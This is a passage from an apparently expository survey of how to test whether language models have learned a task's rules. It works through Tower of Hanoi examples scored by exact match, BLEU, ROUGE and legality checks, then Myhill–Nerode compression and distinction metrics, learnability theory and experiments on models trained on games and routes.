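# Structural consistency metrics and exact-match accuracy as tests of whether language models have learned the rules of a task

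## What the scores measure and what counts as learning a rule

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) at a time. On tasks with strict rules, such as playing chess, planning a sequence of actions or filling in a Sudoku grid, researchers either compare the model's output with a reference answer or run a program that checks it against the rules. The two scores often disagree, because an answer can match nearly all of the reference but contain a forbidden step, or follow every rule without matching any reference. The disagreement matters when judging whether a model has learned the rules or only what good answers tend to look like.

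The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle small enough to score by hand. It has three pegs, here A, B and C, and a set of disks numbered from 1 (the smallest) upwards. All the disks start on A, largest at the bottom, and the player has to bring them to C. Only one disk may move at a time, only the top disk of a peg may move, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take seven. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, put the three-disk solution into their prompt as an example. With the pegs renamed, it serves here as the reference:

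1 A→C, 2 A→B, 1 C→B, 3 A→C, 1 B→A, 2 B→C, 1 A→C

The entry "2 A→B" means that disk 2 goes from A to B. Suppose a model returns one of these instead:

- **X:** 1 A→C, **2 A→C**, 1 C→B, 3 A→C, 1 B→A, 2 B→C, 1 A→C. This copies the reference except at move 2, which puts disk 2 on top of disk 1.
- **Y:** **1 A→B, 1 B→C**, 2 A→B, 1 C→B, 3 A→C, 1 B→A, 2 B→C, 1 A→C. Disk 1 makes a detour over the middle peg, and the rest follows the reference.
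- **Z:** 1 A→C, 1 C→A, 1 A→C, 1 C→A, 1 A→C, 1 C→A, 1 A→C. Disk 1 goes back and forth and nothing else moves.

### Comparing an output with a reference

Exact match is 1 if the output is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The other reference-based scores, known together as sequence similarity, measure how much the output overlaps with the reference.

Token accuracy is the share of positions where the output and the reference have the same token. If each whole move counts as one token, X scores 6/7. Y scores 0/7 because the extra move at the start shifts every later move one position to the right. Z scores 2/7 because its first and last moves happen to match the reference.

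Edit distance copes better with such shifts. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and a program finds it by filling in a table of distances between the first i tokens of one sequence a and the first j tokens of the other, b:

$$d(i,j) = \min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j]\,\}$$

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they agree, and the distance between an empty sequence and another sequence is the other's length. X is at distance 1 from the reference, Y at distance 2 (one substitution and one insertion) and Z at distance 5. These distances depend on the notation. If it left out the peg each disk moves from, Y would be one insertion away from the reference, even though the moves played would be the same.

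Two further scores come from the evaluation of translations and summaries. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, a paper of 2002, count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 they take the precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and they count no n-gram more often than a single reference contains it. Without that limit the candidate "the the the the the the the" would have perfect one-word precision against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the precision is 2/7. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a penalty for short answers:

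$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

where c is the length of the candidate and r that of the reference. For X the precisions are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, which gives 0.64. For Y they are 6/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, which gives 0.68. Z shares no pair of consecutive moves with the reference, so p₂ is 0 and so is the score. (Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole test sets, where the oddities of single sentences average out, so a seven-move sum only illustrates the formula.) They also knew that a sentence has many good translations. On about 500 sentences a human translator scored only 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four.

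Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) is a family of recall-oriented scores for summaries, where recall is how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference. X and Y each share six moves with the reference in the same order, so both get 6/7, or 0.86, although one breaks the rules and the other solves the puzzle.

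### Checking an output against the rules

A structural consistency metric reports the results of a structural check, which is a program that tests an output against the rules of the task. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) define the parts of such a check for nine puzzles: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the next state, a test V that accepts or rejects an action in a state, and a set of goal states G. Starting from s₀, the program checks at each step whether V(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) = 1 and then computes sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ).

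The checker first needs a parser to turn the model's text into a list of actions, and some answers don't parse. Shojaee and colleagues kept only answers in the requested format, so formatting failures didn't affect the score. A stricter evaluator would count answers that don't parse as wrong.

An individual move is legal if the rules allow it in the current state, so a checker needs both the move and the state. For each move, the Hanoi simulator of Shojaee and colleagues checks that the peg numbers exist, the source peg holds a disk, the named disk is on top, and the disk would not land on a smaller one. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) also treats picking up a disk and putting it back on the same peg as an error, which those four tests do not cover, so two checkers for the same puzzle can disagree about whether a move is legal.

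The legality rate is the share of moves that are legal, and it depends on what the checker does after an illegal move. If it skips the move and leaves the disks in place, X scores 4/7, because two later moves also become illegal. Disk 3 cannot leave A at move 4 because disk 2 is still on top of it, and disk 2 is not on B at move 6. If the checker instead tests each move from the position the reference has reached, X scores 6/7. If it stops at the first illegal move, it counts only one legal move. All three conventions are reasonable, but a legality rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

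A sequence is executable if every step is legal when it is taken, and valid if it is executable and also reaches the goal. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) use the terms this way for plans in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. Executability requires a transition rule to update the state after each move, and validity also requires a goal test. Y is valid, Z is executable but not valid, and X is neither. Usage varies between papers. Utsho and colleagues require a valid trajectory to reach the goal in their general definition, but in their entry on the Tower of Hanoi they call a trajectory valid when all its moves are legal.

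State consistency is agreement between the state a model reports or implies and the state its inputs lead to. The checker computes the true state by applying the transition rule to the moves, then compares it with the model's report. It can compare them square by square, but Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, point out that a chess position with a king missing matches the true one on over 98% of the board and makes no sense as a position. They instead compare the sequences of moves that each state permits. Their precision is the probability that a random legal sequence from the reported state is also legal from the true state, and their recall is the probability that a random legal sequence from the true state is also legal from the reported state.

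A small Hanoi case shows how much the two comparisons can differ. After the first three reference moves, disk 3 is on A, disks 2 and 1 are on B, and C is empty. If a model reports disk 1 on C but places the others correctly, it has two of the three disks right. The true state allows 1 B→A, 1 B→C and 3 A→C, while the reported state allows 1 C→A, 1 C→B and 2 B→A. No move is legal in both states, so precision and recall are both 0 for sequences of one move.

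Choosing a move and updating the state are separate skills. *LEAD* (2026) counted errors in each and found that wrong moves dominated in the Tower of Hanoi. Wrong updates dominated in Checkers Jumping, where red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides, and they occurred mostly in long blocks of same-colored checkers. *BeyondBench* (2025) reproduces an answer with both kinds of error, from the small model Qwen3-4B on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. At move 23 the model illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3, and at move 63 its answer stated that all the disks were on C, although the shortest solution has 127 moves.

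Some tasks have no sequence of moves. In Boolean satisfiability, the solver assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. Utsho and colleagues give the example (x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃). Setting x₁ to true and both x₂ and x₃ to false satisfies the first clause but not the second. This answer scores 1/2 if the constraint satisfaction rate is the share of constraints an answer meets, but it counts as a failure if the rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint. Checking an answer requires a parser and the list of constraints, but no transition rule.

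The table below scores X, Y and Z on every measure introduced so far. The legality rate follows the convention of skipping illegal moves. For state consistency, we assume each output ends with the statement that all the disks are on C. The three constraints are that only top disks move, no disk lands on a smaller one, and the tower ends on C.

| Score | X | Y | Z | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
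| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | reference |
| Token accuracy | 6/7 | 0/7 | 2/7 | reference |
| Edit distance (lower is closer) | 1 | 2 | 5 | reference |
| BLEU | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0 | reference |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.29 | reference |
| Legality rate | 4/7 | 8/8 | 7/7 | parser, state, transition rule |
| Executable | no | yes | yes | parser, state, transition rule |
| Valid | no | yes | no | the same and a goal test |
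| Closing statement consistent with the state | no | yes | no | parser, state, transition rule |
| Constraints met | 0/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | parser, constraints, replayed moves |

Z shows that the structural scores can mislead, just as X shows that the other scores can. Z achieves a perfect legality rate and meets two of the three constraints by doing nothing useful.

### When exact match and validity coincide

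If the rules fix a single answer and a single way of writing it, exact match and validity are the same test. For example, any answer to a sum other than the correct string of digits breaks the rules of arithmetic. Similarly, a properly made Sudoku has only one solution, so comparing a completed grid with that solution gives the same result as checking its rows, columns and boxes.

The scores differ when a problem has several correct answers. Utsho and colleagues' two-clause formula has four satisfying assignments out of eight, so exact match against one of them would reject the other three. The three-disk Tower of Hanoi has infinitely many valid solutions, because a player can always add detours like the one in Y, but only one solution takes the minimum of seven moves. If the instructions asked for the fewest moves, exact match would be correct again and Y would fail. Shojaee and colleagues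 do not grade for the shortest solution, so a structural check is the right test for their version of the task.

### How small errors add up over a long answer

Both exact match and validity are all-or-nothing judgments on a whole answer, which makes them very sensitive to length. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure spoils the answer, then an answer of L steps succeeds with probability

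$$p^L, \qquad \text{for example}\quad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.366.$$

So a model that gets 99% of its steps right produces a flawless sequence of 100 steps only 36.6% of the time, a figure Huang and colleagues also give. The formula p^L estimates exact match if success at a step means producing the reference token, and executability if it means making a legal move. In the second case, it doesn't estimate whether the sequence reaches the goal (for Z, p is 1).

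Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Exact match goes roughly as p^L, but the expected edit distance goes roughly as L(1 − p), which is linear in p. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises exact match from 3% to 59% and lowers the edit distance from 2.5 to 0.5. When they tested models of the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition problems, accuracy rose sharply while edit distance improved smoothly on the same outputs. This doesn't make edit distance the better score, because *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task, where a nearly right word is still wrong.

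Exact-match accuracy can seem to collapse as puzzles grow even if a model's success rate per move stays the same. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of a Hanoi solution, so a solver with a constant 99% success rate per move would complete five disks 73% of the time, six 53%, seven 28%, eight 8% and nine less than 1%. This complicates a common inference, suggested by Utsho and colleagues, that a model which really reasons should get worse gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching.

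Real models do not have a constant p, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the independence assumption is false. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how models depart from a constant p. They gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn, so the task required no planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But among models answering without intermediate reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, though this effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering.

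There are also departures in the other direction. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors do not compound uniformly over tokens, and cites as evidence that taking the most common of several sampled answers improves accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because independent errors would also scatter over many wrong answers and leave the right one as the most common.

Checking or voting at every step changes the picture altogether. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move of a Hanoi solution with over a million moves to a separate model call and sampled answers until one led by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong alternative, it wins with probability

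$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the error rate per move falls to about one in 100 million, and the chance of making a million moves without an error rises to about 99%. The system did complete the puzzle without an error. A model can therefore score low on long answers because it sometimes fails at a step it usually gets right, so a low score alone is poor evidence that the model lacks the rule.

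### Three claims about learning a rule

A score can serve as support for any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength:

- **Obedience on the tested cases.** The outputs that the researcher checked follow the rule.
- **Obedience on all cases.** The model would follow the rule on every input that the task allows.
- **Equivalent computation.** The model computes something equivalent to the rule: it keeps track of the same states and updates them in the same way.

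A correct structural check shows whether a model's outputs follow the rules on the tested cases. An exact match with a correct reference answer also shows that an output follows the rules, but when a case has several right answers, an output can follow the rules without matching the reference.

Formal language theory divides obeying the rules on all cases into soundness (no illegal continuations) and completeness (every legal continuation is possible). Tests check only a sample of cases, so a claim about all cases is a generalization with two limits. If 1,000 independently drawn moves are all legal, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That bound also applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. Huang and colleagues criticize earlier studies that reported success in planning or Sudoku after testing on problems of the same size, or from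 the same generator, as the training data, because a model could do well on such tests by recalling and adapting pieces of solutions it had seen. They trained on plans of 3 to 16 actions and also tested on plans of 17 to 32. Test cases that differ systematically from the training data are called out of distribution.

A model that follows a task's rules perfectly may not be computing anything equivalent to them. The three-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, has 27 states and 78 legal moves in all. A lookup table that lists those moves would pass every legality test on three disks, but it would have no entries for four.

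Some researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a probe might predict which peg holds disk 2. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations carry that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to choose its next move.

Harang and colleagues avoid probes because they require access to a model's internals and transfer poorly between models. They argue from outputs instead: if a model cannot produce legal continuations without an estimate of the current state, then producing them shows that it has one. But a model can produce some legal moves by tracking only part of the state. Disk 1 is always on top of its peg and can move to either of the others, so a model that tracked only disk 1 could play like Z forever, with a perfect legality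 rate and no information about disks 2 and 3. Testing whether a model tracks the larger disks requires asking for something that depends on them, such as a legal move of disk 2, a list of all the legal moves, or a finished tower.

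## What formal language theory says about judging a model by its next move

A model that tracked only the smallest disk in the Tower of Hanoi could make legal moves forever by moving only that disk. Formal language theory, the mathematical study of sets of symbol sequences, helps explain when legal moves are evidence that a model has learned the rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to prove that a model has captured all the rules if it allows exactly the legal next moves at every point. They also showed that a model whose next moves are almost always legal may have captured none of the rules.

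### Recovering an automaton

Their framework describes the rules of a task as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols, a starting state and a transition rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. A small example is a game on a board with two columns, left and right, each with room for two disks. The players drop disks into columns that still have room until the board is full. The symbols are L and R, and the state is the number of disks in each column. The sequence L leads to the state (1,0), and both LR and RL lead to (1,1). There are nine such states, plus a reject state that every illegal move leads to and no move leaves.

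In this theory a language is simply a set of sequences. Write L^W(q) for the set of sequences that are legal from state q, and L^m(s) for the set of sequences that a model m can produce after the sequence s, meaning that it gives every symbol along the way a positive probability. The model recovers the DFA if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q) \quad \text{for every state } q \text{ and every sequence } s \text{ that leads to } q.$$

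Vafa and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to one about single symbols: after every legal sequence, the model gives positive probability to all the legal next symbols and to no others. The original condition implies this one because if two sets of continuations are the same, their one-symbol members are the same too. For the converse, each symbol in a legal continuation is a legal next symbol when it comes, so the model can produce the whole continuation. An illegal continuation has a first illegal symbol, which the model gives zero probability, so the model cannot produce that continuation.

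The usual test, the share of a model's top predictions that are legal, is weaker than the condition in the theorem, although the theorem seems to justify it. The test checks one predicted symbol instead of the whole set of possible ones, and a model can score 99% while making errors that the theorem does not allow. Researchers still use this score. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports whether the most probable symbol is a legal continuation, along with the distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution over the legal symbols.

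Three simple models of the two-column game show the difference:

- **Coin-flip** plays L or R with equal probability, whatever has happened so far.
- **No-three** also plays at random, but never chooses the same column three times in a row.
- **Left-first** plays L while the left column has room, and then R.

Thirteen legal sequences, including the empty one, leave the game unfinished. On average across these sequences, Coin-flip's next move is legal 69% of the time, No-three's 85% and Left-first's 100%. But from an empty board, Left-first can produce only LLRR, one of the six possible games, so its perfect score is not evidence that it has recovered the automaton.

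### Why nearly right can be far from recovery

Vafa and colleagues argue against relying on near-perfect scores, using a larger version of Connect-4 that they call cumulative Connect-4. It has seven columns of height n, and play continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Their model picks each column with probability 1/7 at every turn, so its predictions contain no information about the board.

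If the columns are 1,000 high, each can hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, and it has room in 1,000 of these 1,001 cases. All seven columns have room in

$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

of the states, and in those states every choice is legal. A random choice is often legal in the other states too, so the legality rate over all states is about 99.9%. The model's chance of getting through a whole game is another matter. To make 7,000 legal moves in a row it has to put exactly 1,000 disks in each column, and the probability of that is about one in 100 billion.

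The tall columns make this an extreme case. On a board six high, as in the ordinary game, only 34% of the states have no full column, and the random model's legality rate drops to about 86%. These figures also count every state equally, though real games reach some states more often than others. In other tasks too, a legality rate depends on how often the rules forbid anything, so it needs a baseline, such as the score of a model that ignores the state.

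Graded scores can hide failures in the same way. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) points out that KL divergence averages over all states and transitions, so a model can look close overall while missing the transitions a researcher cares about. The paper therefore splits the divergence into contributions from individual states, transitions and symbols.

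### Telling two states apart

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s shows what a better test has to check. Two sequences are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A DFA can describe a language if and only if the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such DFA has one state for each class. So for any two different states of the smallest DFA, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

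That continuation may be longer than one move. In the two-column game, L leads to (1,0) and R leads to (0,1). Both columns have room in both states, so no single move distinguishes the states, but LL does, because it is legal after R and illegal after L.

Vafa and colleagues call the set of sequences that are legal from both states the Myhill–Nerode interior. For (0,1) and (1,0) it contains L, R, LR and RL. The Myhill–Nerode boundary contains the sequences that are legal from the first state but not the second, and that become illegal from the second only at their last symbol. For (0,1) against (1,0) it is

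$$\{LL,\; LRL,\; RLL\}.$$

With the states in the opposite order, the boundary is RR, RLR and LRR.

Interiors can be enormous. Vafa and colleagues show two cumulative Connect-4 boards that have the same legal next moves. The shortest boundary sequence for this pair has four moves and the longest has 30, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards. A model that confused the two boards would pass every test limited to those sequences.

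### Compression and distinction

The metrics that Vafa and colleagues propose compare the true boundary with the boundary that the model's own behavior implies. Let s₁ and s₂ be sequences that lead to the states q₁ and q₂. Let D be the set of sequences that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and B the true boundary between the two states. D′ and B′ are the model's counterparts: D′ contains the continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, and B′ contains those members of D′ that it rejects after s₂ only at their last symbol. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right:

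$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D'|}{|B|}$$

Boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that reflects a real difference between the states:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B' \cap D|}{|B'|}$$

Sequence distinction applies both measures to sequences that lead to different states. Sequence compression takes two sequences that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty and the model's should be too. The pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 if the model accepts even one continuation after the first sequence but not after the second. The published scores are averages over many sampled states or pairs of states.

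We can work out the scores for the two-column game by hand. The table uses LR and RL to test compression, since both lead to (1,1), and R and L to test distinction. The exact model picks a legal move at random.

| Model | Legality rate | Compression | Boundary precision | Boundary recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 69% | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| No-three | 85% | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Left-first | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
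| Exact model | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Coin-flip accepts every continuation after every sequence, so its boundary is always empty. Its recall is 0, but its compression is perfect because it treats all histories alike. A high compression score therefore means little unless the distinction scores are also high.

No-three correctly accepts LL after R and rejects it after L. It fails to reject LRL and RLL after L because neither produces three equal moves in a row. It also rejects RR after LR but accepts it after RL, although LR and RL lead to the same board. Left-first tracks the board perfectly, and its recall is low only because it never accepts more than one next move.

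Real boundaries are usually too large to list. For their map of Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after one of two sequences and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. The model fails the comparison if it rejects even one, so taking too few samples can only make it look better than it is. The score also depends heavily on the length of the continuations. A model trained on random routes scored 100% on compression with continuations of one symbol and 50% with full-length ones.

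It is also hard to decide what a model accepts. Neural language models normally give every symbol at least a tiny probability, so under the strict definition they all accept everything, as Coin-flip does. Vafa and colleagues count a symbol as accepted if its probability is above a threshold, which they set at 0.01. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.000001 raised the random-routes model's compression score from 0.16 to 0.99 and cut its distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. No threshold they tried gave a perfect result, and neither did accepting the few most probable symbols instead. At 0.0001, however, the same model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall, so how badly it fails depends partly on the threshold.

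### Measuring the difference in probabilities

Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, a workshop paper of 2025, compare probabilities directly. They say that a model (ε, δ)-matches a DFA if it meets two conditions:

1. After any two sequences that lead to the same state, the model behaves similarly, with a divergence of at most ε.
2. After sequences that lead to different states, the probabilities it gives to the continuations that the DFA treats differently diverge by at least δ.

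A good match has a small ε and a large δ. The paper introduces Myhill–Nerode Divergence to measure how well a model separates valid from invalid continuations, and applies the framework to transformers (the kind of neural network behind most language models) trained on artificial languages.

The two conditions correspond to compression and distinction, but they are graded. Suppose a model gives a legal move a probability of 0.011 after one sequence and 0.009 after another that leads to the same state. With a threshold of 0.01, this is a complete failure of compression, but under Laufer and Kleinberg's definition it is a slight divergence. (Their ε is a tolerance, not the threshold that Vafa and colleagues also call ε.) Their definition is stricter in one respect, because it covers all sequences that lead to a state, while an average over sampled pairs can be good even when some pairs fail.

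In the two-column game, Coin-flip meets the first condition with ε = 0 but fails the second for any positive δ, since it gives LL a probability of 1/4 after both R and L. The exact model gives LL a probability of 1/4 after R and 0 after L. Left-first gives it 1 after R and 0 after L, the widest possible gap. So a model can separate states sharply while leaving out most of the legal games, and boundary recall is the measure that detects this omission.

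### What a model can learn from examples

Left-first is sound because it never makes an illegal move, but incomplete because it cannot produce every legal one. Coin-flip and No-three are complete but unsound. Recovering an automaton requires both soundness and completeness. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) defines soundness for a model together with a way of choosing moves, such as always taking the most probable one. By that definition, a model that gives illegal moves some probability is still sound if it never chooses them.

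In 1967, Mark Gold studied whether a learner can acquire these properties from examples. He framed the problem as a game, which *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) revisits. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a list of candidates and reveals its members one by one, in any order, so that every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses which language on the list is K. It never sees an example of something outside K, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right. It identifies K in the limit if its guesses are correct from some point onwards.

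Gold proved that no learner can do this for all regular languages, the languages that DFAs can describe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain the argument with sets of integers. Suppose the candidates include the set of all integers and, for each k, the set of all integers from −k upwards. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "all integers from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do because that may be the right answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and carries on upwards until the learner names "all integers from −1 upwards", then does the same with −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the correct answer is "all integers", but the learner has named something else infinitely many times.

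Kleinberg and Mullainathan set an easier task, in which the learner only has to produce a new member of K at each step. It succeeds if, from some point onwards, everything it produces is in K and has not yet appeared among the examples. They prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, provided it can check whether a given sequence belongs to a given language on the list.

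Using the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples so far fails when a language that contains K and more comes before K, because, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, no example from K will ever rule the larger language out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm builds a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the ones before it. At step n it generates from the last language in the chain among the first n candidates. After enough examples, K is in the chain and every language after it is a subset of K, so *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it as safe to generate from those languages.

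Suppose the candidates are the positive multiples of 1, 2, 4 and 8, in that order, and K is the multiples of 2. If the first four examples are 8, 16, 24 and 40, all four candidates fit, and the algorithm generates from the multiples of 8. It might produce 32, which is correct, but it will not produce 2 or 6 until an example outside the multiples of 8 appears. In general, the algorithm can generate from ever narrower parts of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan described this as a tension between validity and breadth, and left open whether every successful method must face it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* showed that the tension is unavoidable for a large family of language models.

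Balogh and Jelasity conclude from these theorems that soundness is the most one can hope for from training on samples, and they test only for that. Their conclusion is correct as a guarantee covering all regular languages, but it is less informative about any particular game. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that a learner can identify any language from a finite list of candidates, and for a fixed set of symbols there are only finitely many DFAs with at most n states. The chess games of up to 150 moves also form a finite set, which a learner that always guessed "the games seen so far" would eventually identify, though only after seeing every game in it. The practical obstacle in such cases is the number of examples needed, which theorems about learning in the limit do not address.

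Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, consider a learner that also sees, at every point in each example, which next symbols can still lead to a member of the language and whether the sequence so far is itself a member. If the language contains only strings of 1s, ordinary examples never rule out "all strings of 0s and 1s", but a label marking 0 as not allowed does so immediately. They prove that a finite set of labeled examples is enough to identify the correct DFA among all those with at most n states. So a record of all the legal moves at each turn contains information that a record of the moves played lacks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient method can use this information to find the correct DFA in every case.

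### Objections, replies and extensions

Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their metrics is that they require a known DFA. Many rule systems don't have one. No DFA can check brackets nested to any depth, for example, because that takes unlimited memory and a DFA has a fixed number of states. Balogh and Jelasity require only a function that gives the legal continuations of a sequence, however complex the rules are. They also call the acceptance threshold ad hoc, and avoid it by searching for legal sequences after which the model's chosen move is illegal. In *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) adapt the idea of a two-part test to general-purpose models, for which no automaton is available. In their version, a model's answers should stay consistent across prompts that mean the same and differ across prompts with different intentions.

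Researchers can also extract an automaton from the model, as Bhattamishra and colleagues did with transformers trained on 11 artificial languages. They queried each model until they had a DFA for the strings it could produce, then compared this DFA with the correct one. For some imperfectly trained models, the comparison revealed illegal strings even though every string they had sampled from those models was legal. This strongly supports looking beyond samples, but the method still needs a cutoff for which symbols count as possible, and it becomes slow when the extracted DFA has many states, as with poorly trained models, whose DFAs typically had thousands.

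*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) raises a more basic objection. A language model is a probability distribution and a formal language is a set, so scoring next-symbol accuracy treats the model as if it were a classifier. The paper instead measures the KL divergence between the model and an automaton with known probabilities. This removes the mismatch, but the score then depends on more than whether the model knows the rules. A model that knew every rule would still score badly if its preferences among legal moves differed from the automaton's.

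Preferences among legal moves can also lower boundary recall. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a model can't learn to separate illegal moves from bad ones through ordinary training on high-quality chess games, since both are rare or absent in the data. If a legal blunder falls below the acceptance threshold, the metric counts it as a move the model classifies as illegal. Left-first's recall of 1/3 is misleading in the same way if it is read as a measure of how well the model tracks the board. This may partly explain why, in both the Manhattan and the Othello experiments of Vafa and colleagues, models trained on random sequences got better distinction scores than models trained on purposeful ones. Preferences can't easily explain low compression or low precision, because a player with fixed preferences should treat the same position the same way however it arose.

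*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a study of a model trained on taxi routes, offers another explanation for low compression. The test combines routes and continuations that may be unlike anything in the training data, and the study argues that these combinations expose failures to track location along the way. To check this, it kept pairs of routes fixed and moved the goal farther away, which made the continuations longer. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but in 99.8% of conditions the model's activations still showed both routes arriving at the correct shared intersection. Across seven ranges of distance, compression was strongly negatively correlated with illegal moves (−0.957).

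A simple calculation shows why the compression score could be sensitive to length. Thirty continuations of 50 symbols each involve 1,500 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, a pair of routes would pass only 22% of the time. A model that makes errors later in a ride has still not recovered the automaton, because recovery covers continuations of every length. But a low compression score doesn't show that the model failed to recognize that the two routes lead to the same place, although that is the natural interpretation.

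Other researchers have used the metrics to compare training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next symbol. The model's compression score on the Manhattan data was 0.71, the highest of the four methods compared. The paper defines this score as the share of cases in which the model produces identical continuations, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a model to predict several symbols at once raised compression and slightly lowered distinction precision. Coin-flip is the extreme case of this trade-off, because it merges all histories and tells no states apart.

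### From theorems to trained models

Cumulative Connect-4 proves that next-move legality can fail as a test, since one counterexample is enough. It doesn't show how many trained networks resemble the random model, or whether the errors of a network that scores 99.9% on chess are scattered at random or concentrated in one rule.

Recovery also concerns only what a model can output, so a lookup table like the one for the three-disk Tower of Hanoi could achieve it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) instead proposes a definition based on the inside of the network. The computation has to pass through a representation of the state of the world, and that representation must not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a model behaves when adapted to new tasks. Their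 models trained on planetary orbits consistently failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to new physics problems, and behaved as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

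## Experiments on models trained only on games, routes or artificial languages

In the cleanest experiments on how trained networks fail, researchers train a small model from scratch on sequences that follow known rules, such as chess games, taxi routes or strings of an artificial language. Because they know the rules, they can use a program to check any output, including one that nobody has written before. They also know the training data, so they can keep test cases out of it, or train a second model on different data and compare the two.

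A general-purpose model offers no such control. If it plays a legal chess move, outsiders can't easily tell whether it worked the move out or had seen the position in its training text. A model trained from random weights only on such sequences has never read a rulebook or seen a picture of a board, so it learned whatever it gets right about the rules from the sequences.

### Played moves and legal moves in chess

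Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 chess games. Their notation gives each move's start and end squares but doesn't name the piece, so f1b5 moves whatever stands on f1 to b5. To predict the end square, the model has to work out from the earlier moves which piece is on f1 and what is in its way.

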